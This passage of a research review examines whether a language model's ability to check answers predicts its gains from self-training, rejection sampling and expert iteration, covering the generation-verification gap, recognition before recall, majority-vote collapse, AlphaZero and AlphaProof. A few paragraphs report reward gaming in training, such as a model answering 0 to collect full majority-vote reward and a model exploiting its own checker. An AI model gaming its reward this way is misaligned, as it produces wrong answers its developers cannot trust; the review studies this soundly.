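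Gains were also larger on mathematics problems, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions about science, social science and common sense. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that checking a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it, while a Sudoku grid or a logic puzzle is easier to check than to solve. Gains were smaller on matrix multiplication too. A program can check the product instantly, as it can a Sudoku grid, but a model has to redo the multiplication.

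### What a near-zero gap can mean

Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from self-verification in Qwen3 and DeepSeek's models, while Song and colleagues found a relative gap that grows with pretraining compute. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the age of the models, because older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also gained more in their tests.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. Verifier gain is measured in percentage points, and Song and colleagues' gap didn't grow with compute either when measured that way. Song and colleagues also worked mainly with base models, and their trend didn't hold in either Qwen series with post-training. Neither study shows that self-checking adds more correct answers for stronger models than for weaker ones.

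The strongest models gain almost nothing, and there are two possible explanations. They may no longer be able to tell their good answers from their bad ones, or they may already be finding and correcting mistakes before they finish answering. Lu and colleagues favour the second explanation because Qwen3's and DeepSeek's answers so often contain phrases that suggest checking. This evidence is indirect, because they searched for a list of expressions that included "wait" and "mistake" and did not measure how many errors the models catch.

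Comparing Qwen models before and after post-training gives some further support. Average accuracy rose by 8.2% in the Qwen2.5 family and by 35.4% in Qwen3. In both families, the gain from self-verification shrank while the gain from judging other families' answers grew, so the models had evidently not lost the ability to judge. This pattern could arise because post-training led the models to do some of their checking while answering, or because their remaining mistakes had become harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues' results somewhat favour the second explanation. They ran Qwen3 without extended reasoning, and verifiers still missed most of Qwen3-32B's mistakes.

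Exhaustion and absorption lead to different forecasts. If a model's judgement is exhausted, its successor will need information from elsewhere, such as an external checker or new data. If the model has absorbed its checking skill, any improvement in that skill directly improves its answers. Accuracy could then rise quickly from release to release while the gap stayed close to zero.

The generation-verification gap measures only the checking that a model has not already done while writing. It suits base models that answer without checking their work, which are the models Song and colleagues designed their measurements for. For a model that reasons at length, a large gap still shows that the model has some usable judgement that its answers do not yet reflect. A gap of zero can occur whether the model is stagnating or improving rapidly. Self-training can also shrink the gap to almost nothing,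 as Song and colleagues saw within two or three rounds.

Measuring the gap with extended reasoning switched off would help distinguish the explanations. If the gap reappeared, and filtering the short answers recovered much of the accuracy gained from extended reasoning, absorption would be the likelier cause. If the gap stayed at zero, the cause would be either the model's poor judgement or mistakes too subtle for it to detect.

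### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Most of these experiments test finished models, but Davidson and colleagues tested models during training. They wrote ten sentences for each of 150 invented facts and trained two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 on these sentences alone. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the model could recall a fact when asked, and whether it could recognise the fact by accepting the right answer and rejecting a wrong one.

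All eight models could recognise the facts before they could recall them. For a time, a model's recognition was far above chance, but it could recall almost none of the facts. The gap usually closed with more training, though Phi-4 Mini, one of the smaller models, still had one at the end. Training loss, the standard measure of how well a model fits its training data, did not show when the gap opened or closed, so a developer would have to test recognition and recall separately to see it.

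Recognition also lasted longer than recall when the researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts. Recognition declined at first, then levelled off, and it stayed higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts.

In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences to give each fact a new answer. The models switched to the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. But when asked to judge, they accepted both, since the new sentences didn't include any statement that the old answer was wrong. Frontier models have a slight form of the same problem. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were worse at rejecting a song that had held a given chart position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from that week's top ten. A model may therefore recognise a claim from training without having learned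 whether it is still true.

Frontier models also recognise details of real, moderately covered events that they can't reliably recall. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score about half the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time.

Recall and recognition scores are hard to compare directly, because guessing gives about 50% on questions with two possible verdicts and almost nothing on questions that ask for a game's exact score. If GPT 5.4 knows some of the results and guesses evenly on the rest, its average recognition score of 84% on those basketball games means that it recognises 68% of them, which is still well above its 50% recall.

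Averaged over share prices, basketball and lottery numbers, however, its recognition score is 73%, or 46% after the same correction, and its recall score is 45%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 66% on corrected recognition and about 65% on recall. These averages suggest that the uncorrected gaps of 28 and 18 points mostly reflect guessing, but they combine subjects with very different coverage, so they don't rule out a gap for moderately covered ones.

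The gap between recognition and recall can mislead when it isn't corrected for guessing. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, recalled practically nothing and scored 39% on recognition, which is worse than guessing. Yet it has the largest uncorrected gap of the three GPT 5.4 models. This doesn't affect the main finding about the order of learning, because in the training experiments recognition rose well above chance while recall was still near zero.

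Even when a model verifies answers better than chance, it may need less knowledge to judge an answer correctly than to produce one. The altered basketball scores were up to ten points off, so a model that remembered a game only roughly could reject some of them. Davidson and colleagues also found that raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium left its recall at 45% and made it more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements.

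### Why filtering trivia answers gains so little

Song and colleagues' results on trivia seem to show no such gap. Across 21 base models and 3,610 questions, filtering never raised a model's score by a full percentage point, and it lowered one model's by 2.3 points. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen these facts often enough to recall everything they could recognise. This is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B, which answered only 41% of the questions correctly and so can't have seen most of these facts often enough to recall them.

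A better explanation is that the two groups asked models to judge different things. A model might always recall 40 out of 100 facts, recognise another 30 only when shown the answer, and do neither for the last 30. It would recognise 70 right answers if researchers supplied them, but it would gain nothing from filtering its own samples, because every sample is already correct for the 40 facts it recalls and wrong for the other 60. Even if it rejected all its wrong answers for the 30 facts it can only recognise, it would have no right answer to choose instead.

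Some real models will write the correct answer once in fifty attempts. Filtering could help them, but only if the verifier rejects nearly all of the other 49 answers. For trivia, Song and colleagues used only one-word verdicts, which had given erratic results on mathematics, so a better method might have found a somewhat larger gap. Davidson and colleagues also define a measure for judging a model's own answers, but they didn't test how much models gain by filtering their own samples.

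### Recognition as a leading indicator

Of these measurements, recognition of supplied facts comes closest to a leading indicator, a quantity that changes before the one it predicts. Davidson and colleagues showed that, as one model keeps training on the same facts, recognition improves first and recall follows. Comparisons between finished models show only that good solvers tend to be good verifiers.

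This order can also help predict where a successor will improve. A successor can't improve on facts that the current model already recalls, and facts that the current model doesn't recognise may need much more training data. Facts that it recognises but can't recall are the most likely to improve with moderate further exposure. Someone outside the laboratory could make this forecast with only a list of facts, plausible wrong answers and access to the current model.

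The forecast depends on the next model's training data including more about the same subjects, which outsiders usually can't know. Testing two successive models would help show whether a gap between recognition and recall comes from learning or forgetting. Rising recognition suggests learning, while falling recall with stable recognition suggests forgetting.

The evidence from frontier models is also somewhat indirect. Davidson and colleagues compared how the same model handled events from different years, and didn't check whether a later release could recall the facts that an earlier one only recognised. Their training experiments used short, clear sentences and models that had already finished their main training, whereas a new model learns most of its facts from much messier text.

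In these experiments, repeated exposure to the facts turned recognition into recall. No verifier selected any answers, so the result supports a forecast about the effect of more data but provides little evidence about training on answers that a verifier accepts. It also may not apply to mathematics or programming, because a model can sometimes work out a proof it has never seen, which it can't do with a fact like the score of a basketball game from 2013.

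## Self-training on a model's own verdicts

A model that trains on its own verdicts gets no new facts from outside, such as the scores it could learn from more text about basketball, and nothing outside it corrects a wrong verdict. When it accepts a wrong answer, it trains on that answer, so its successor (here the same model after another round) tends to make the same mistake more often. The generation-verification gap measures how much one round of selection can add, but a forecast also has to estimate how many rounds will help and where the gains will stop.

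### How quickly the gap closes

Song and colleagues repeated the loop on four Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using school mathematics questions from GSM8K. In each round, a model reasoned about each of its answers before calling it correct or incorrect, then trained on the ones it had called correct. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the large models as in the small ones. With one-word verdicts, the 7B model's gap closed in a single round. Such verdicts push accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100% straight away, while verdicts with reasoning raise it slightly on most questions and leave room for improvement in the next round. Part of the first round's improvement in the 7B and 14B models came from better answer formatting.

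Over the rounds, pass@k rose when k was small and fell when k was large. The models became more reliable on problems they often solved, but stopped solving some that they had solved only once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspect that the models could not recognise rare correct answers, so training made those answers disappear. Losing them also hurts later rounds, which can select only from answers that the model still writes. Perfect verdicts might not remove the limit. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) used an exact program to check every answer, but gains did not accelerate from round to round, and the original model still had a higher pass@k than the trained one at large k.

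### A formula for the final level

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to calculate where self-training ends. They measure performance by the model's uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to an answer, averaged over problems. Lower values are better. U_s is the uncertainty of an ordinary sampled answer. U_v is the uncertainty of a selected answer: the model writes 16 answers, scores them, discards those with low scores and keeps the one with the highest length-adjusted probability. The gap is G = U_s − U_v.

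Two coupled equations then describe training, with time t counted in passes through the training problems:

dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Both uncertainties fall, and they fall faster when the gap is large. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so ordinary answers catch up with selected ones. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b)

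The gap therefore shrinks exponentially towards b/k, at which point both uncertainties stop changing. Adding up the whole fall in U_s gives the final level:

final U_s = initial U_s − α/(α − β) × (initial G − b/k)

Suppose that U_s starts at 100 and U_v at 60, so the gap is 40, and that α = 3, β = 1, k = 0.15 and b = 1.5. The gap shrinks by 30 and stops at 10. The formula multiplies that 30 by 3/2, so U_s falls by 45.

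| Passes | U_s | U_v | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 88 | 56 | 32 |
| 5 | 65 | 48 | 17 |
| 10 | 57 | 46 | 11 |
| Limit | 55 | 45 | 10 |

U_s falls by more than the starting gap because the selected answers also improve during training. The size of the extra fall depends on β. If β were 0, U_s would fall by 30, and if β were 1.5, it would fall by 60. The same starting gap can therefore lead to very different final levels, and a forecaster can't determine α or β before self-training starts. Sun and colleagues estimate them by fitting curves to a run already under way. A forecaster can't safely borrow them from a related model either. Among three versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the fitted α was 146 for the version with the least earlier training and 16 for the one that had already gone through reinforcement learning.

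The curves fit well. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, they account for more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten passes. But these fits use all ten passes, and almost any smooth curve that levels off is easy to fit once all the data are in. A test of forecasting would fit the curve to the first three passes and predict the tenth. Sun and colleagues recommend using early fits to decide how long to train, but this validation doesn't test early fits.

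Falling uncertainty is also weak evidence of improvement, because the training directly minimises the uncertainty of the selected answers. Phi-4-mini did improve, from 30% to 45% on MATH training problems. But Phi-3.5-mini's uncertainty on the same problems had no significant correlation with its accuracy, and after several passes both fell, so the model was becoming surer of its answers while getting more of them wrong. Equations that contain only uncertainty can't distinguish these two runs, and so far they describe self-training better than they predict it.

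Sun and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a little outside information by replacing some of the model's selected answers with answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3. Compared with self-training alone, this raised final accuracy on MATH by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, it made almost no difference for Phi-4-mini and lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 0.8 points. Both models had already reached 89% on GSM8K without DeepSeek-V3, which solves 91% of the problems itself, so its answers could add little.

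### How capable a model has to be

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, compared self-training with training on true labels. They used Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which the model has to work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. Each additional person makes the puzzle harder. They trained three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on puzzles with two or three people, then tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

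For each puzzle, the model wrote eight answers and judged each one 16 times. Training then made answers the model had clearly approved more probable than answers it had clearly rejected. In a second version, the model also criticised and revised its answers, and learned to prefer revisions it had accepted to the drafts it had rejected.

| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Own verdicts, best threshold | Own criticism and revision | True labels |
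|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

With revision, the 12B model reached 98.5% of the accuracy it got from training on true labels. It already solved nearly half the puzzles before training, so its share of the available gain, meaning the improvement from true labels, was lower, at 87%. The 4B model got 72% of its available gain and the 1B model got none. Self-training was also risky for the 1B model, because three of the four approval thresholds that Qi and colleagues tried lowered its accuracy, and a developer with no labelled puzzles would not know which threshold to choose.

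Revision failed in the 1B model because it made correct answers wrong about as often as it fixed wrong ones, especially on harder puzzles. In a sample of 100 answers from the 4B model, one revision turned 27 from wrong to right but also turned 12 from right to wrong.

The 1B model was also a poor judge. On a test with 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, it accepted 32% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones, which is hardly better than guessing. The 4B model accepted 52% and 42%. After one round of self-training, the 4B model's rates improved to 62% and 18%, so the second round should have helped more than the first. If every puzzle were equally hard, filtering with those rates would raise accuracy on puzzles with two or three people from 71% to 89%. The second round raised it to only 74%. The test was small and used training puzzles, so it may overstate how well the model judges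 answers. A shortfall would also occur if the remaining errors were concentrated on puzzles that the model nearly always gets wrong, or if it kept approving the same mistakes.

Over three rounds, the 4B model's accuracy on the full test rose from 31.0% to 40.7%, then 43.3%, then 44.1%, so about three quarters of the total gain came in the first round. Its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 32 attempts stayed close to 78%. Self-training mostly made the model more likely to solve puzzles it could already sometimes solve.

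The advantage of true labels over the model's own verdicts was clearest on the hardest puzzles, those with six to eight people. After one round of self-training, the 4B model solved 17.5% of these, up from 10.3%. A second round raised this to about 20%, as did moving on to training puzzles with four or five people. When Qi and colleagues instead used true labels for the second round, on the same easy puzzles as before, the figure rose to 30%. None of these runs trained on puzzles with more than five people, so the extra improvement came from more accurate labels on easier ones.

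Size alone doesn't determine whether a model is capable enough. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17% of the puzzles before training, 19% after self-training, and 31% after training with true labels. It has more parameters than the 4B Gemma model but was worse at this task and gained less. Qi and colleagues suggest that self-training on these puzzles needs a starting accuracy of roughly 30%. Four models are too few to establish that threshold, and it would probably differ for other tasks.

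### Training a model to judge

If poor judgement limits self-training, a developer could train the judgement. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three Qwen2.5 models answer mathematics problems and rewarded them only for judging those answers correctly. They also trained copies of the models in the usual way, by rewarding correct solutions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and the change in accuracy at judging another model's solutions.

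| Model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, change from training to solve | Judging, change from training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | +0.4 | +16.7 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | −4.6 | +5.9 |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | +4.4 | +5.0 |

Models trained only to judge answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and the 7B model did so with answers about a quarter as long. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best averages for the 1.5B and 7B models. Chen and colleagues also inserted mistakes into partly finished solutions and asked the models to continue. The model trained to judge recovered more often, which suggests it had learned to catch errors while solving.

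They conclude that learning to judge improves solving but not the other way round. In the two smaller models, training to solve did not improve judging. At 7B, it improved judging almost as much as training to judge did, so the asymmetry may be limited to small models.

This is the closest thing to a direct experiment on whether verification skill causes improvement, because the researchers raised the skill and then observed what happened to the answers. But the training still depended on an answer key, which determined whether each verdict earned a reward. Chen and colleagues also discarded problems on which every answer was wrong. For a forecaster, the result means that today's gap is not a fixed limit. A developer with an answer key can improve a model's judgement, which may in turn improve its answers, even if the model would have gained little from training on its original verdicts.

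### Agreement as a verdict

A model can also produce verdicts without examining any answer, by sampling several answers to a problem and treating the most common one as correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, used such majority votes as the reward for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first the model improved at least as fast as a copy trained on true answers. Then its accuracy fell while agreement among its answers kept rising. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) had reported the same pattern. He, Zuo and colleagues tuned the settings extensively, but even the most stable ones only delayed the collapse until about 1,000 training steps.

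*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 training steps, correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. All its sampled answers agreed, so they earned the full reward. This kind of damage may be limited to the subject the model trained on. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that collapsed after training on majority votes in mathematics did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge, but models that collapsed after training on their own confidence got worse at those tasks too.

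The theory of sharpening predicts a milder failure. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote rewards drive the probability of a model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is right. A model would then keep its initial favourite on each problem rather than switch to answering 0 on all of them. But the proof treats each problem separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one changes its answers to others. He et al. found no collapse with 32 or 128 training problems, even when almost all the votes in a set of 32 were wrong, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to a direction of change that many problems share and that grows stronger as the number of problems increases.

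Shared parameters also help explain why majority votes work so well at first. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, calculated how one training step would change five models if the rewards came from votes and if they came from true answers. On average, the two changes pointed in the same direction. A problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from other problems in the batch. Even on problems where the vote was wrong, the step usually made the correct answer more likely.

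Training a model on its own verdicts works only if the effects of the wrong labels cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the true labels at random, the direction of training did not change. When they flipped the same share by a rule that favoured short answers over long ones, training no longer followed that direction. True and false positive rates don't distinguish these cases, because two verifiers with identical rates may make random mistakes or systematic ones. Even when the mistakes were random, the model trained on true answers performed better by the end.

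Closed loops do not always collapse. He and colleagues also had models check their own work on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Checking an expression is easier than finding one because it takes only a calculation rather than a search. After about 200 steps, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checking, but their accuracy recovered and the number of correct solutions kept rising. A 1.7B model that had already learned to follow instructions went from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version improved with only one of the two checking prompts, so changing a prompt's wording can reverse the forecast for the same task and model size.

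### Forecasting from the starting model

The step at which self-training collapses may help predict how much a model can improve. He et al. trained seven models on majority votes and recorded the step at which almost none of the rewards matched the true answers. Models that collapsed later gained more from separate training with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 did, and finding it took less than a fifth of the computation of full training. They say the method requires no true answers, but their definition of collapse depends on them. The comparison also covers only seven models and one mathematics competition, so it helps to predict which model will improve but offers little guidance on which tasks it will improve at.

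Predicting the collapse without running the training is harder. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* describes a forecast based on how strongly training on one problem would affect the untrained model's answers to others. The forecast ranked runs by risk fairly well, but it underestimated how often they collapsed and was right no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. The outcome can also depend on a run's history. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a bonus for varied answers could keep a model from collapsing onto a single answer, but it sometimes failed to reverse a collapse that had already happened.

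Verification accuracy alone predicts gains poorly here. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the 4B Gemma model correctly judged 81–89% of answers to MATH problems, depending on the prompt, but only 53–60% of answers to Knights and Knaves puzzles. Yet one round of self-training added 9.7 points on the puzzles and 1.6 on MATH. The model already solved 76% of the MATH problems, which left less to gain, and for the MATH test it had trained on a different, more open-ended set of problems.

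A measured gap is a better guide because it takes the starting accuracy into account, but only for a short period. If filtering a model's answers raises accuracy by ten points today, the next round of self-training will probably add about that much on similar problems, minus whatever the training fails to reproduce. Most of the gap may then be gone, so the forecaster should measure it again. A forecast of steady improvement over many rounds is justified only if the training has a source of new information, such as an answer key, a program that checks the answers or a stronger model.

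## Rejection sampling and expert iteration with an external checker

An external checker can add information in every round, so a model's own verification skill doesn't have to limit its progress. But the model still has to write a correct answer at least occasionally, and the checker has to reject the wrong ones.

### How many problems yield a training example

Coverage is pass@k over a whole set of problems, or the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample has probability p of being correct, expected coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a developer has a perfect checker and draws 64 samples for each of 1,000 problems.

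| Chance of success per sample | Correct answers among 64,000 samples | Problems with at least one correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6,400 | 999 |
| 1 in 100 | 640 | 474 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 64 | 62 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 | 6 |

At a success rate of 1 in 10 per sample, almost every problem yields a training example. At 1 in 10,000, only about six do, and the developer would need roughly 6,900 samples per problem to get a correct answer on half of them. All four sets of problems are equally checkable, but the last gives the developer almost nothing to train on.

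A forecaster who draws 64 samples for a single problem can't easily tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of success from a 1 in 10,000 chance, because in both cases all 64 will usually be wrong. Drawing thousands of samples for every problem would help but takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) estimate coverage with fewer samples by fitting a curve to the spread of success rates across problems and spending most of their samples on the hardest ones. With 10,000 samples in total, they predicted the results of drawing 10,000 samples for every problem more accurately than earlier methods did. However, they assume that every problem has some chance of success, so their method can't identify problems that the model will never solve.

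### Learning from an answer key

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, on questions that had known answers but almost no worked solutions. Each round had four steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer for every training question, following a few worked examples.
2. The developer keeps the reasoning wherever the answer matches the key.
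3. For each question that the model got wrong, the developer gives it the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads there. If the model reaches the answer, the developer keeps the reasoning and deletes the hint.
4. The developer trains the original model on everything kept, and the new model starts the next round.

The hint step extends coverage to questions the model fails. Without it, those questions provide no training signal, and improvement ends when the model stops solving new ones. In the addition task, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with hints. Without hints, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

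On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 37% to 69% without hints and to 73% with them. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it rose from 3% to only 10% without hints and 11% with them. Both tests have an answer key, but by the end the version with hints had usable reasoning for 87% of the CommonsenseQA training questions and only 29% of the GSM8K ones. Hints accounted for only half a percentage point of that 29%, so GPT-J could seldom construct a solution even when given the answer.

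Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, replaced hints with heavy sampling. Their method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, uses one round:

1. Train a model on human-written solutions to the GSM8K training questions.
2. Have it write 100 new solutions to each question.
3. Discard solutions with a wrong answer or a calculation error, and keep only one of any group that uses the same equations in the same order.
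4. Train the original model on the human-written and the kept solutions together.

They applied it to five models from Meta's LLaMA series.

| Model | Correct solutions per 100 samples (training questions) | Different correct solutions per question | Test accuracy, human solutions only | Test accuracy, kept solutions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 53.3 | 5.25 | 35.9% | 41.7% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 60.8 | 5.19 | 41.6% | 47.5% |
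| LLaMA 13B | 62.5 | 5.26 | 43.0% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 71.6 | 5.29 | 50.0% | 54.8% |
| LLaMA 33B | 88.7 | 2.78 | 54.6% | 54.5% |

The 33B model wrote more correct solutions than the other models but gained nothing from them. It had overfitted the training questions, so its correct solutions were mostly repeats. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the number of different solutions determines the gain. In support of this, adding solutions from several models raised LLaMA 7B to 49.3%.

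The table also provides a rough test of whether the generation-verification gap predicts improvement. An answer key that filters perfectly would raise accuracy on the training questions to 100%, so the gap ranges from 47 points for LLaMA 7B to 11 for the 33B model. As the gap predicts, the 33B model has the smallest gain. But among the other four models, the gap falls from 47 points to 28 while the gain on the test stays between 4.8 and 6.1. The gap is also six to eight times as large as the gain. One likely reason is that the models had already trained on human solutions to these questions, so a forecaster should measure the gap on new ones.

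Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, repeated the process with Google's PaLM 2 models on MATH's competition problems and on APPS, a set of programming exercises. They call their method ReST-EM:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, or 64 programs for each exercise.
2. The developer keeps those that match the answer key or pass the tests, up to ten per problem so that easy problems don't dominate.
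3. The developer trains the original model on these solutions and uses the result to generate the next round's.

Most of the improvement on MATH came in the first round. The largest model reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. A single round with three times as many solutions gave 40.3%, so repetition helped slightly. On APPS, the second round lowered test accuracy. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising on both datasets, which suggests overfitting to a fixed set of problems. The checker could still grade more solutions, but there were no new problems to solve. APPS had only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 in MATH.

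The external checker also seems to have preserved rare correct answers. After ReST-EM, the largest PaLM 2 model had a higher pass@k at every k that Singh and colleagues tested. When Song and colleagues trained models using the models' own verdicts, pass@k fell at large k.

The largest gains came on problems that the original model had solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Selection with a perfect checker adds 1 − p to accuracy, where p is the model's success rate, so the hardest solvable problems should have gained the most, but they supplied fewer correct solutions to learn from. Easier problems left less room to improve. A moderate success rate today is therefore a better sign of a large gain in the next round than a very low one.

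Rejection sampling and expert iteration collect a large batch of answers from a fixed model, then train on that batch. Standard reinforcement learning instead updates the model continuously and samples from the latest version. Developers scaled up that approach for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, but rejection sampling remained a common way to make training data. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a version in which a stronger model, such as GPT-4, writes the solutions for a student model. The gap between the student's ability to verify answers and its ability to generate them then poorly predicts how much it will improve, because the correct answers come from another model.

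### Search as the stronger player

Repeated sampling is a simple way to get better answers than a model gives on its first attempt. A search that looks several steps ahead can do much better. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides:

1. A neural network, the apprentice, plays against itself to produce a variety of positions.
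2. In each position, a search program, the expert, simulates thousands of continuations and selects a move based on how they end.
3. The network trains to imitate the expert's choices.
4. The search uses the improved network to decide which moves to explore, and this makes the expert stronger for the next round.

Anthony and colleagues say the speed of learning depends on how far the expert outperforms the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. These two factors correspond, respectively, to the gap and the update error in Song and colleagues' bound. When a language model trains on its own verdicts, the gap closes within a few rounds, whereas in expert iteration the fourth step widens it again.

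The Hex experiments show how large this effect can be. After training, the network played about as well as the search it had imitated, winning 87 of 162 games against it. Using the network to guide the search then produced a player that beat the original search in 97% of games, while doubling the original search's simulations gave a win rate of only 56%. Later in training, networks playing without any search beat search-guided players from earlier rounds, and the best player was still improving when the experiment ended.

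AlphaZero applied much the same method to chess, shogi and Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues started with a network that played at random and gave it only the rules. The network learned to predict both the moves that the search selected and the result of the game. Within four hours it overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. The four hours understate the computation involved, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games throughout.

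The rules of a game provide a perfect checker for the final result, and self-play also solves the coverage problem. A beginner who plays another beginner often wins, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. The difficulty of a mathematics problem is fixed, so a model may fail every time if the problem is too hard.

### Theorem proving had a checker long before it had results

Lean, a proof assistant that dates from 2013, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms. It is about as reliable as a checker can be, and a program can run it automatically. Yet formal mathematics was not among AI's early successes, which suggests that checkability does not determine when AI masters a task.

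In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) tried to find a substitute for the self-play used in games. They gave a model about 31,000 formal statements of varying difficulty, most of them from Lean's mathematical library. In each round, the model searched for proofs, Lean checked them, and the researchers trained the model on the proofs that passed.

Their most informative experiment used 5,600 artificial inequalities, sorted by how many known results a program had combined to create them. The researchers provided proofs for another 100 easy ones. At the hardest level, repeated search with an unchanging model proved none of the 800 statements, while a model trained between rounds proved six. The gain is small, but it shows that coverage isn't fixed. Learning from easier statements allowed the model to prove some harder ones, which is the kind of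 transfer that Song and colleagues looked for in self-training and didn't find.

Progress on real competition problems was modest. On the miniF2F test set, which consists of formalised school competition problems, the final model proved 29.6% of statements with one search each and 36.6% with 64 searches each. Polu and colleagues wrote that the model could rarely chain more than two or three difficult steps.

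AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, did far better with the same kind of checker. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into 80 million formal statements. The system tried to prove or disprove each one, so a translation that didn't match the original problem could still be useful, because it was still a valid formal statement.

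| | Polu and colleagues | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 774 million | 3 billion |
| Statements for training | about 31,000 | about 80 million |
| Computing for the main training | about 2,000 GPU days | about 80,000 TPU days |
| Best result on miniF2F's test problems | 36.6% | 99.6% |

The comparison is approximate because the chips differ and AlphaProof's results are on a corrected version of the test. AlphaProof also used far more computing power on each problem to get its best score, but it reached 96.3% with two minutes on one chip.

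When a problem was still too hard, AlphaProof generated many variants of it, including simpler ones, and trained on those before returning to the original, which creates coverage for that single problem. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a leading contest for school students, this training raised the share solved from 44% to 58%. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had together solved four of that year's six problems, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three of the four, after two to three days of this training on each.

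In the eleven years between Lean's first appearance and that medal, the networks, the computing power and above all the supply of problems changed far more than the checker did. Checkability correctly predicted that training would eventually improve models at formal mathematics, but not when, or which parts of mathematics would improve first. With its largest computing budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of past Olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics, though Lean checks proofs equally well in all three.

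Coverage is a better guide to the near future. Before expert iteration, Polu and colleagues' model proved 28.5% of miniF2F's validation problems with one search and 41.2% with 64. Afterwards, it proved 33.6% with one search, closing 40% of that gap. On the other three test sets, it closed between 34% and 48%. Assuming beforehand that training would close a little under half of the gap between pass@1 and pass@64 would therefore have given a good forecast. But this pattern comes from one model and one training run, and the 2022 figures would not have suggested 99.6%. Coverage can help predict the effect of a few more rounds on the same problems, but adding millions of new problems changes the coverage itself.

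### Checkers that accept wrong answers

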